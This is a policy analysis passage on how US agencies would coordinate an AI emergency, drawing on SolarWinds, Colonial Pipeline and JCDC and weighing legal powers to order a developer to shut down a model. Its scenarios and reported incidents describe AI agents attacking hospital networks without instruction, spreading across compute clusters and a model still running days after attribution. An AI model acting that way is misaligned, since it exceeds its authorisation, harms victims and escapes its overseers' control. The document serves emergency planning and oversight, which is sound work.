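Officials who act on forecasts will sometimes act unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher takes this risk seriously for Class 2, because shutting off power and production could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He generally advises against automatic triggers at that level, and wants verification with extremely high confidence, as well as approval from the highest political authority. He concedes that such confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

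How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. If an action costs C and would prevent harm worth H, it is worthwhile when the chance of that harm is greater than C divided by H. Suppose misuse of an AI model could cause $1 billion of damage. Calling the agencies together for a weekend might cost $1 million, which would be justified if the chance of that damage were above 0.1%. Delaying the model for a month might cost $300 million, so the chance would have to be above 30%. These figures are invented, and officials will rarely have good estimates of the cost or the harm. But the calculation shows why the same forecast can justify a meeting and early warnings without justifying a shutdown order.

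The calculation leaves out that unnecessary warnings make people take later ones less seriously. From 2002 to 2011 the Department of Homeland Security published a colour-coded terrorism threat level that never fell below yellow, the middle of its five colours. People learn little about what to do from an alert that is always on. The department replaced the colours with advisories that describe a particular threat and have an end date.

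The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2023) considered what a national cyber alert system could learn from hurricane and terrorism alerts, and how CISA would measure whether such a system worked. Hurricane warnings show that the public will accept action on a forecast. However, forecasters can check their methods against many past storms, while officials have very few AI emergencies to check against. A developer's test may also miss what a determined attacker could do with a model, or exaggerate what the model can do outside the laboratory.

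A national plan could keep the cyber severity levels for damage that has happened or is under way, and record a forecast of further harm separately. The forecast would give the worst plausible harm, how soon it could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and how confident the assessors are. A serious but uncertain forecast would be enough to call the agencies together and alert the people most at risk. Response measures that would disrupt other companies or essential services would need a second assessment from someone other than the developer. Each forecast would expire after a few days unless officials renewed it with their reasons, so that an outdated forecast does not stay in force because nobody wants to cancel it.

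## Coordinating the agencies: SolarWinds

Once officials rate an incident at level 3 or above, they can form a Unified Coordination Group (UCG) to coordinate the responding agencies. The clearest record of how these groups work comes from the winter of 2020–21, when agencies formed one for the SolarWinds espionage campaign and another for attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers.

### How a UCG works

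The National Security Council, the White House's Cyber Response Group, or any two of that group's agencies can call for a UCG without an order from the president.

The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) normally sit on a UCG, because each leads a line of effort. The federal agency responsible for an affected industry also joins, as the Department of Energy would for an attack on power companies. The group can also invite other agencies, state governments, foreign governments and companies.

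Companies take part voluntarily. The 2016 plan, which CISA now publishes, limits seats to those with significant responsibility, jurisdiction, capability or authority in the particular response. Their representatives should be able to approve the group's action plan and commit company staff and equipment to it. Other companies can act as liaisons, who comment on the action plan but aren't responsible for carrying it out.

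A UCG agrees on objectives, divides up tasks, shares information and keeps public statements consistent. If an incident also causes physical damage, the UCG works jointly with the group managing that damage. But it cannot command its members. Under the White House directive, a UCG does not alter the agencies' authority, and each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment unless agency heads agree otherwise. Even when an incident affects several federal agencies, each one decides when to restart its own systems, and the lead agencies and the White House budget office can only make written recommendations.

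Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) lists its usual members as senior officials from the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments and from the main intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The group receives regular updates and recommends options to the deputy secretaries when a decision needs more senior approval.

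It is less clear who chairs these meetings. The annex names the White House cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor", but the first Trump administration abolished that post in 2018. The 2016 plan names the president's homeland security adviser instead. An AI plan that sends disputes to this committee should specify which current official chairs it.

### The SolarWinds campaign

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold network management software called Orion to many businesses and federal agencies. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company, perhaps as early as January 2019, and hid a backdoor in genuine Orion updates. Customers could download the altered updates from late March to early June 2020. The malicious code stayed dormant for about two weeks and then contacted the attackers' servers, so the attackers could choose which victims to pursue.

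SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update, and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. A National Security Council official put the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. These figures come from the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), which also notes that the attackers used other techniques besides the Orion backdoor. The company's estimate may therefore understate the number of victims of the whole campaign.

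FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, found the first evidence of the attack in November 2020 and made it public in December. By then the altered updates had been circulating for more than eight months. A UCG cannot prevent this kind of delay, because agencies form one only after someone has noticed an incident.

The table compares the response to SolarWinds with the response to the Microsoft Exchange attacks. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in its email servers, which put about 400,000 customers at risk worldwide. The White House later blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

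| Step | SolarWinds | Microsoft Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| CISA issues an emergency directive | 13 December 2020 | 3 March 2021 |
| UCG begins | 16 December 2020 (announced) | 16 March 2021 (first meeting) |
| Formal attribution | 15 April 2021 | 19 July 2021 |
| UCG has dissolved | By 19 April 2021 | By 19 April 2021 |

In both cases CISA took the most urgent federal step before the UCG began. Its SolarWinds directive ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or switch off machines running the affected versions of Orion. CISA didn't need a UCG for this, because federal law lets it issue emergency directives to civilian agencies. It cannot issue them to companies.

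The UCG agencies said on 5 January 2021 that the attackers were probably Russian, more than three months before the formal attribution. In the Exchange case, the UCG ended three months before the government named those responsible. Responders evidently don't have to wait for a formal attribution before acting, or keep a UCG running until they have one.

Under the annex, a UCG dissolves when the response no longer needs the resources of more than one agency, which can happen well before the danger is over. CISA issued further requirements at least three days after the SolarWinds group dissolved. In May it published full instructions for removing the intruders and gave agencies with signs of continued activity until 16 July, or 90 days from discovery, to finish.

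### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO interviewed the agencies in the two UCGs and asked the 24 largest federal agencies what lessons they had learned. The UCG agencies were CISA, the FBI and ODNI, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials from three of these four agencies said the groups had improved coordination. The groups met daily at first and later a few times a week. The National Security Council held a weekly meeting and received daily reports from ODNI. An FBI official said this contact helped the bureau work quickly with other agencies on security advice for victims.

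Officials also said that working with companies had helped them establish the scale of the SolarWinds campaign and, in the Exchange case, see how many servers their owners had repaired. But only the Exchange group made companies formal partners. About ten joined, and they helped track the incident and identify obstacles.

Sharing information was slower. Different classification levels prevented intelligence agencies, law enforcement and companies from all seeing the same material, and CISA found it hard to pass on what it received from law enforcement. Staff also sent out much of the information manually. Officials from ODNI and CISA wanted a shared channel other than email.

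The other main problem was missing evidence. Some agencies kept network logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the intruders had been inside for months. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their after-action reports, eight said gaps in network and log coverage had kept them from responding quickly. Five said they had to buy or reconfigure tools because their existing ones were inadequate. CISA had asked agencies whether they could reconstruct the previous 180 days of activity on their networks. Eleven of 23 civilian agencies said they could, six said they couldn't, and the others gave no clear answer or had no affected network to check.

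The complaints about sharing and logs are more informative than the praise for the UCGs. Officials had an interest in saying that their own group worked well, but little to gain from admitting that their logs were missing. GAO also had no similar incident without a UCG for comparison. Carolyn Maloney, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, concluded from the review that the government still had significant gaps in its ability to respond to advanced attacks (House Oversight Committee, *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response*, 2022).

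The agencies didn't fully follow the procedure for learning from a UCG either. The annex requires a review each time a UCG dissolves, with a report within 30 days. The National Security Council carried out a 60-day review of the SolarWinds response, but officials told GAO that there would be no formal review for Exchange. The Cyber Safety Review Board never examined SolarWinds, which was supposed to be its first review.

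### The same seats in case C

Suppose a developer has just recognised that the AI agents breaking into hospital networks are its own. CISA would take its usual role and help the hospitals. The FBI would collect evidence, and ODNI would check whether a foreign intelligence service was involved. The Department of Health and Human Services would join the response as the agency responsible for hospitals.

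A UCG is less certain to include anyone who understands the model. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for the information technology sector, so the group would not automatically include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. CAISI could join by invitation. NSA supported both earlier groups and could do so again with its own AI specialists.

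The developer's seat is the hardest to fill well. The company meets the 2016 plan's test for membership better than anyone else, since only it can stop the AI agents at their source and search its records for other copies. But it would sit with FBI agents who might be investigating it, in a group that has to protect law enforcement investigations. It would also learn confidential details about the hospitals, which might later sue it.

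The 2021 groups did not face quite this situation. SolarWinds and Microsoft might have been embarrassed about their security, but both wanted to stop the foreign governments behind the attacks. An AI developer probably wants its agents stopped too, but it has more reason to dispute what they did and whether it should have noticed earlier.

Leaving the developer out would be worse, because the agencies would plan containment without the people who could carry it out. Officials could hold two sets of meetings, one for the developer, CISA and CAISI to run containment together, and another for the FBI to discuss its evidence with other agencies. The FBI would still need to tell the containment team at once about anything that could help stop the agents. Writing this exception in advance would be easier than negotiating it while hospitals were under attack.

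### Who would lead

Six bodies have a plausible claim to lead the federal response in case C.

| Body | Basis for its claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Leads asset response and can warn and help victims | Cannot order a developer to stop its agents, and has lost many staff |
| FBI | Leads threat response and can seek warrants for evidence | May have no crime to investigate |
| NSA's AI centre | Has technical specialists and access to foreign intelligence | Belongs to a military intelligence agency with no lead role under PPD-41 |
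| CAISSI | Tests advanced models and deals with their developers | Has no assigned role under PPD-41 |
| National Cyber Director | Has a legal duty to prepare the federal response to major cyberattacks | Has a small office and no response teams |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy and has the president's backing | Is a policy group with no known response staff |

PPD-41 names a lead agency for each line of effort but none for the response as a whole, and it predates the last three of these bodies. Even the division between CISA and the FBI is unclear for the most urgent task, stopping the AI agents. The FBI leads threat response, which includes action to "mitigate the immediate threat", while CISA leads asset response, which includes helping victims to "reduce impacts". Both agencies could reasonably claim responsibility for talking to the developer, or each could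 assume that the other was doing it.

This overlap mattered less in SolarWinds. The FBI could pursue Russian intelligence officers while CISA told agencies to disconnect Orion, and neither task depended much on the other. In case C, the FBI's source of evidence, the cause of the damage and the means of stopping it are all at the same company. If two agencies make conflicting demands, such as one to preserve a running system as evidence and another to shut it down immediately, somebody has to choose within minutes.

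NSA has already published advice for organisations that use AI agents, which it says CISA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies backed. But giving advice on how to run agents safely doesn't make an agency responsible for stopping one that has escaped. NSA would also be an awkward choice to lead the response at American companies and hospitals, because it is an intelligence agency inside the Defense Department.

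The Super Intelligence Force has the strongest political claim to the coordinating role. President Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), makes it responsible for coordinating the government's dealings with both AI companies and critical infrastructure providers. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, has said its priorities include how government and industry respond when something goes wrong. MeriTalk reported in October that he also said the force had "immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations affected by its agents and patch their systems. That amounts to directing a response, although the agents had done little damage.

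The Force's role, though, is formally advisory. Its reported charter asks it to develop recommendations with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Hindustan Times, and the White House has released few details. The leaders named in the charter all have other full-time jobs. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that CISA has been absent from the White House's public discussion of the Force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may be more involved in private. If it isn't, the people talking to the developer could have little contact with the people helping the victims.

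Clayton is also Director of National Intelligence and, since late November, has been acting National Cyber Director while Kirsten Davies seeks Senate confirmation, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office in interim capacity*. One person with three of the relevant jobs could settle some disputes quickly. But none of those jobs gives him command of the FBI or CISA, and he would be judging disputes in which his own intelligence office had a stake. A senior administration official also told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that Clayton intended to stay as acting director only until Davies was confirmed.

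CISA is the best default choice for case C. The first hours would mainly involve warning victims, cutting off access and getting the developer to stop its agents, none of which requires evidence of a crime. CAISI could supply people who understand the model, and the FBI would still control its own investigation. CISA is short of staff and had no confirmed director in late November, and Sabin quoted a former senior cyber official who said that the country had no cyber leadership team in place. These are good reasons to rebuild the agency, but they don't make a policy group with no responders a better choice. A designated White House official could still help by calling a reluctant chief executive and ruling on disputes.

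The same default works for the hospital break-ins in case A and the theft in case B, but the FBI has a larger role because there are people to pursue. Case D has no victim to help, so CISA's claim is much weaker.

### Four months or four days

The SolarWinds UCG lasted about four months. It spent much of that time finding a careful spy who had been hiding in government networks, and an extra week of planning was tolerable, if unwelcome. AI agents can move much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters in less than 13 hours.

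In the SolarWinds response, the UCG was announced three days after CISA's directive. At that pace, a four-day emergency would be three-quarters over before the group existed. At the pace of the Exchange response, the emergency would have ended nine days before the group first met. PPD-41 does not require these delays, and two agencies could request a UCG within an hour of a report. Officials were also probably in contact before either group formally began.

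Once formed, the group would also have to work differently. Daily meetings would give it only four chances to make decisions, and the National Security Council's weekly meeting might not fall within that time. The agencies would need a line open day and night, staffed by people who could act without consulting their headquarters. The group could still meet once a day to decide on public statements, extra staff and requests to other companies.

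A faster schedule would not solve the problems GAO found. Agencies cannot obtain security clearances for a developer's engineers in four days, or recover logs that nobody kept. A plan for a four-day emergency would therefore have to settle several things beforehand:

- Duty officers at CISA and the FBI need authority to request a UCG by telephone at any hour, even before anyone has rated the incident's severity.
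- Agency heads can agree in advance to place some CAISSI staff under CISA's direction for the first few days. PPD-41 allows agencies to share operational control in this way, but only by mutual consent.
- Every frontier developer should name an executive who can halt all runs of a model and whom officials can reach at night.
- Technical details that help to stop an attack, such as internet addresses and the name of the model, should go to victims and developers through an unclassified channel without case-by-case approval.
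- The UCG should not dissolve on the developer's word alone. In July, OpenAI found a related model still running nine days after the attribution.

Agencies would then have to rehearse the plan. The annex to PPD-41 already required them to include its procedures in their exercises and to train a senior executive for each agency's role in a UCG. A useful exercise for case C would start on a weekend, with acting officials on duty and nobody yet knowing whose agents are responsible.

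## Acting on systems that a company owns: Colonial Pipeline

A Unified Coordination Group can agree that someone should shut down a system, but a private company usually controls that system. Under US cyber policy, a company that suffers an incident runs its own response, while federal agencies advise it, offer help and investigate. The May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline tested this affected-entity rule on a company whose decisions affected much of the East Coast.

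### What the rule asks of each side

Under the 2016 plan that CISA publishes, agencies should still contact the company together and offer help, especially if the incident may become more severe. The government coordinates any public statement about a significant incident with the company as far as it can. Responders also have to balance the investigation, national security and public safety against the company's need to get back to work.

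This is reasonable because companies own and operate most of the country's critical infrastructure and know their equipment better than any agency does. They also lose money for every hour it is out of action, which gives them an incentive to repair it quickly.

### What Colonial decided alone

Colonial's pipeline runs more than 5,500 miles from Gulf Coast refineries to New York Harbor and carried about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. A control-room supervisor ordered the pipeline shut down. Staff began at about 5:55 and had stopped all of it by 6:10, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive's prepared statement to the Senate.

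The attackers, a criminal group called DarkSide, had encrypted office computers. Colonial did not know whether the attackers could also reach the separate network that controls the pipeline, so it shut the whole pipeline down. Every employee had the authority to stop work for safety reasons, and the supervisor did not need permission from an executive or the federal government.

That evening Blount decided to negotiate, and the next day Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The FBI and CISA advise victims not to pay, because ransoms encourage more attacks. Blount told a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company understood the decision was "solely ours as a private company" (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Experts hired by Colonial checked that DarkSide was not on the US sanctions list, but Blount could not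 say whether anyone had spoken to the Treasury office that keeps the list.

Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, five days after the shutdown. It is unclear how much the ransom helped. Blount said the decryption key worked but was "not perfect", and a month after the attack the company was still restoring seven finance systems.

In June the Department of Justice announced that it had used a warrant to seize 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom. This was 85% of the coins, but it was worth roughly $2.3 million, about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had fallen.

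A company can have interests that differ from the country's even when it is not to blame for an attack. Stopping the pipeline protected Colonial and probably the public too. Paying the ransom is harder to justify as serving the public. It may have brought fuel back sooner, but it also rewarded the attackers, which harms other companies.

### How the government learned and what it did

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning, and the FBI brought CISA into a call just after noon. Four days later, CISA still lacked the technical details it needed to warn other companies about the ransomware, according to Breaking Defense's *CISA Lacks Key Data on Colonial Hack* (2021). CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators he did not think Colonial would have contacted the agency directly. Blount rejected this in June, saying the company would have called if the FBI had not, according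 to Breaking Defense's *Pipeline CEO Defends Company's Cyber Info Sharing* (2021). Nobody can know what Colonial would have done, but the missing data shows that a company can cooperate from the first morning and still leave the agency responsible for warnings short of information.

The White House made the Department of Energy the lead federal agency. Colonial briefed the department, which brought in the other agencies dealing with fuel supply and the restart, while the FBI and CISA handled the investigation. A company in an emergency has little time to brief many agencies separately, and Blount found the single contact so helpful that he recommended it for future attacks.

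Most of the government's effort went into softening the effects of a shutdown that it did not control. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists the measures taken by 11 May:

- The Environmental Protection Agency waived a fuel standard for one week in parts of three states and Washington, D.C.
- The Department of Transportation relaxed limits on driving hours for people hauling fuel in 18 states and Washington, D.C.
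- North Carolina and Georgia allowed heavier tank trucks.
- The federal pipeline safety agency agreed not to penalise Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked some of the usual qualifications.

The Department of Homeland Security also waived the Jones Act, which normally reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels, for two companies. One was the refiner Citgo, which planned to move about 200,000 barrels, according to MarineLink's *Second Jones Act Waiver Granted to Citgo After Colonial Outage* (2021). That is less than a tenth of what Colonial carries in a day, and news of the waiver came two days after the restart began. Meanwhile, panic buying had caused shortages in 11 states and Washington, D.C., GBH (2021) reported. The waivers may have helped some areas but could not replace the pipeline.

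### From voluntary advice to security directives

Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport screening, had relied on voluntary compliance. In late May it issued a directive requiring pipeline operators to report cyberattacks to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator, and check their defences against its recommendations. A second directive in July added specific protective measures.

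TSA could issue the first directive within three weeks because Congress had already given it the power to impose urgent security requirements without waiting for public comment. No agency has a comparable power over AI developers. The attack also revived the debate in Congress about mandatory incident reporting, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021). Congress passed its incident-reporting law, CIRCIA, the following year.

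### When the owner is a frontier developer

In case C, where a developer's agents attack hospitals without being told to, the hospitals are the affected entities. The developer's systems may be working normally, so the rule gives the company no special claim to run the response. But PPD-41 also gives the government no extra power over the developer. Officials who want the agents stopped have to persuade the company or find a law that lets them compel it.

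They would also depend on the company for most of their information. Many outside engineers understand how pipelines work, but a frontier developer holds the model and the logs, owns or rents the computers, and employs most of the people who know how the model behaves. CAISI can test a model, but it cannot quickly learn how a company's internal systems work.

The developer's conflict of interest affects several decisions. If it stops the agents, it may lose revenue or weeks of research, while the hospitals bear most of the harm if it waits. It may also be reluctant to share its logs and slow to warn the victims because it fears lawsuits. Once the attack is over, it will want to resume work before outsiders are satisfied that doing so is safe.

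Competition could lead a company's leaders to keep a dangerous system running even if they are acting in good faith. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose safety staff ask to slow the pace of research. Its leaders refuse because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system first. The scenario is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often this happens.

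A plan for AI emergencies should therefore apply the rule differently to the victim and the developer. Each hospital would still control its own repairs and could turn away the developer's engineers, even if officials had told the developer to patch the systems its agents affected, as Clayton said officials told Anthropic to do. The developer would operate its own off switch because it knows how, but it shouldn't have the final say on whether to stop, what evidence to keep or when to resume.

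### Legal powers over a developer

The government has several ways to compel a company, but Congress wrote none of them for this situation.

| Power | What it plainly allows | What is disputed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants and court orders | Searching for and seizing evidence of a crime | Whether an uninstructed attack is a crime, and whether a warrant could authorise a shutdown | Hours for a warrant, longer if the company contests an order |
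| Defense Production Act | Moving government orders ahead of other customers' orders | Whether it can make a company stop or redesign a product | Hours to issue an order, possibly months in court |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Freezing assets and blocking transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Whether it reaches an American model without a clear foreign link | Hours to days once the president has declared an emergency |
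| Export controls | Requiring a licence before foreigners receive controlled technology | Whether a private letter can cut off every foreign user of a commercial model | Hours |
| AI-specific law | No general federal power to order a shutdown | How much force the administration's unpublished AI framework has | Not available unless Congress acts |

**Warrants and court orders.** Investigators can get a warrant to search a company that is not a suspect if they have good reason to believe that its premises or systems hold evidence of a crime. In case A, they could use a warrant to get the developer's records of the attackers' accounts. In case C, the legal basis for a warrant may be strongest before anyone knows who is responsible, when the break-in still looks like an ordinary crime. It weakens if the company then shows that nobody intended the attack.

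Investigators can move faster to preserve evidence. Federal law lets them tell a communications or remote computing provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. It is uncertain whether this covers the logs of a developer's internal tests. Even if it doesn't, the company has a strong reason to keep them, because destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

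Courts have occasionally let the government act directly on private machines. In April 2021, a federal court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers without the owners' prior consent. But the FBI removed only specific malicious files and left the servers running. Shutting down a company's AI model would be a much larger step, so the operation is weak support for it.

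The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) describes its use in the COVID-19 pandemic, the 2022 baby formula shortage and the recovery from Hurricane Maria. The act's definition of national defence, which the Mercatus Center quotes, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. In an AI emergency, the government could use the act to get computing capacity or expert help for hospitals. Under Commerce Department rules, it can require a company to respond to an emergency order in as little as six hours.

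An order to stop would be different, because the act is mainly a way to get companies to supply things. A government could argue that the power to allocate computing capacity includes the power to deny it to a dangerous model, but that would be an aggressive reading. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that the allocation power might suit an AI emergency, though it also recommends updating the act.

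Past attempts to use the act on AI companies were controversial and did not involve a shutdown. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers share safety test results. An opinion article in The Hill, *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, called this an abuse of a law meant to prevent shortages. President Trump later repealed the order. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to obtain Anthropic's models on its own terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the legality of this depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the act's ambiguities could help either side. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so a plan that relies on it needs a fallback.

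Before using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes in whole or substantial part from abroad. The act suits case B if a foreign group has stolen a model, because officials could freeze the group's assets and stop American companies from selling it computing power. It is a poor fit for case C if the threat is domestic.

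The government has already used **export controls** to take two commercial models offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Loveless says in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that the company complied within hours and that the order covered its own foreign employees.

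The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Under the act, Commerce can privately send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to semiconductor exporters, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways around the models' safeguards. It described the weaknesses as minor and common to other models.

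Loveless sets out the argument for the order: export controls have long covered software, and a frontier model is the kind of dual-use technology they exist to govern. Export controls would still be a poor tool for case C, because they restrict who may receive a technology, and agents in an internal test may be running on the company's own computers under American supervision. The June order stopped all customer access only because the company could not, or chose not to, separate foreign users from American ones.

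**AI-specific law.** An executive order of June 2026 and an unpublished framework have given the administration what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. In October it was still unclear which models the system covered. The power to approve new releases gives officials no direct control over a model that a company uses only in its own research.

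The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Courts might still have to decide how such a law fits with free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) lists machine speech, expressive software and accelerated rulemaking among the unresolved legal questions about limits on dangerous AI.

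The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) considers the Defense Production Act, export controls and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising existing tools, but concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation. The paper covers oversight in general, but an emergency tests existing laws harder because officials cannot spend weeks arguing over which one applies.

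### Should the government be able to order a shutdown?

The best argument for leaving the decision to the developer is that a Colonial supervisor who knew the system stopped it between 5:55 and 6:10, before any agency could have held a meeting. Officials who know a system less well may also stop more of it than necessary. An order to shut down a whole model could cut off hospitals that rely on it, when the developer could have stopped only the harmful runs. Developers have also paused work voluntarily, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

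A government might also use the power for other purposes. In the February dispute, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the government labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*. Just Security notes that the dispute led some to suspect that the June order targeted Anthropic in particular. Commerce could have answered that suspicion by explaining the threat and what the company had to do about it. Developers that fear such treatment may be less willing to call the government when something goes wrong.

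But a developer's expertise doesn't help if the developer decides not to act. Voluntary cooperation fails when a company denies that the agents are its own, disputes the danger or fears losing ground to a rival. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government halt development of a dangerous system and secure its weights within 48 hours of the first warning signs, but no existing power clearly allows officials to do both.

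Even a willing company might prefer an order, because it could cite the order to customers who complain about a broken contract. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages for complying with orders issued under it. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

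The case for a power to order a shutdown is stronger, provided the power is narrow. Officials would specify which activity must stop, the deadline and which records to preserve, and the developer would choose how to stop it. The order would lapse after about 72 hours unless a judge extended it, and the government would publish its reasons as soon as that was safe. A developer that had already stopped its agents would have little reason to fear such an order.

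The Kill Switch Act's requirement to maintain a working shutdown capability may matter more than the power to order a shutdown, as OpenAI's nine-day search for its own research models suggests. Like Colonial's shutdown, an AI shutdown also needs a plan for the people who depend on the system. Agencies could list in advance which hospitals and utilities rely on each model, and which rules they would relax to let those users switch quickly to another supplier.

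### Cloud providers and public weights

Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, so officials can also ask the cloud provider to act. The provider can suspend an account or cut off machines without understanding the model that runs on them. This is a useful fallback if the developer refuses to act or cannot be reached, but it may stop unrelated work and erase evidence held in the machines' memory.

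The provider matters more in case B, because thieves may rent computers to run a stolen model. But providers don't normally inspect what their customers run, and a careful thief could divide the work among several companies under false names. US officials could ask American providers to close the accounts, and could seek warrants for their records. If the computers are abroad, the officials would need help from a foreign government, which might itself have ordered the theft.

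A model with publicly available weights has no single owner who can stop it, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Wasil and colleagues write that nobody can "unrelease" stolen weights either. Hosting sites could remove the files and cloud companies could refuse to run them. These steps would slow new users but would not affect someone with a copy and enough computing power of their own. They could also hurt defenders, since Hugging Face used an openly available model to investigate the July attack.

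Containment then has to happen at the possible targets. If the model is good at hacking, CISA can warn the owners of vulnerable systems, who decide for themselves what to repair or disconnect, as Colonial did. If it helps people design biological weapons, one place to intervene is the companies that make DNA to order, but Wasil and colleagues warn that a model might design sequences that the companies' screening would miss.

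## Planning with companies in advance: the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

Officials who need a company to close accounts or stop a model on short notice will do better if they already know its engineers. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's attempt to build those contacts before an emergency. Unlike a Unified Coordination Group, it is permanent, so companies and agencies can write response plans together and stay in touch between incidents.

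### How JCDC works

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, announced JCDC on 5 August 2021, three months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2021) listed nine founding companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and AT&T. They were to work first on ransomware and on a framework for responding to incidents at cloud providers.

The collaborative's legal basis is the defence authorisation act for 2021, which created a joint cyber planning office. CISA's *JCDC FAQs* list the agencies that Congress assigned to the office: the Department of Homeland Security, Cyber Command, the NSA, the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies join voluntarily, and membership does not affect their chances of winning federal contracts.

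By May 2024 JCDC had 321 partner organisations from 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA's Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). For most planning efforts, CISA chooses 20 or fewer of them for their expertise on the problem. Members talk mainly on the messaging service Slack, where some channels are permanent, some last only as long as a particular threat, and smaller ones handle sensitive operations. They label what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol, which uses colours to show how widely recipients may share it.

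CISA considers JCDC an operational body and directs policy questions elsewhere, so companies are supposed to send threat analysts or incident responders. Each year JCDC selects the most important subjects for joint plans. Each plan has its own rules for when it takes effect and who carries it out, so an AI plan would need to specify who can activate it at short notice.

### Log4j and Ukraine

JCDC was four months old when details of a flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free tool that many programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a vulnerable machine by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j. Software makers, cloud companies and security firms each had part of the information that defenders needed.

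CISA brought together senior people from JCDC companies to compare what they were seeing. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a Washington think tank, credits JCDC with swiftly coordinating federal and industry experts as they worked to limit the danger. IT Brew's *How JCDC is building trust between public and private partners* (2022) reported that trust among members still appeared strong after the first year, and cited Log4j as a case in which members knew whom to call.

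Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised fears of cyberattacks on American companies. People who briefed the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee described government and industry exchanging intelligence in nearly real time, and the committee considered this a strong model to build on. CISA's *JCDC Success Stories* claims wider benefits, including faster updates to the agency's catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already using.

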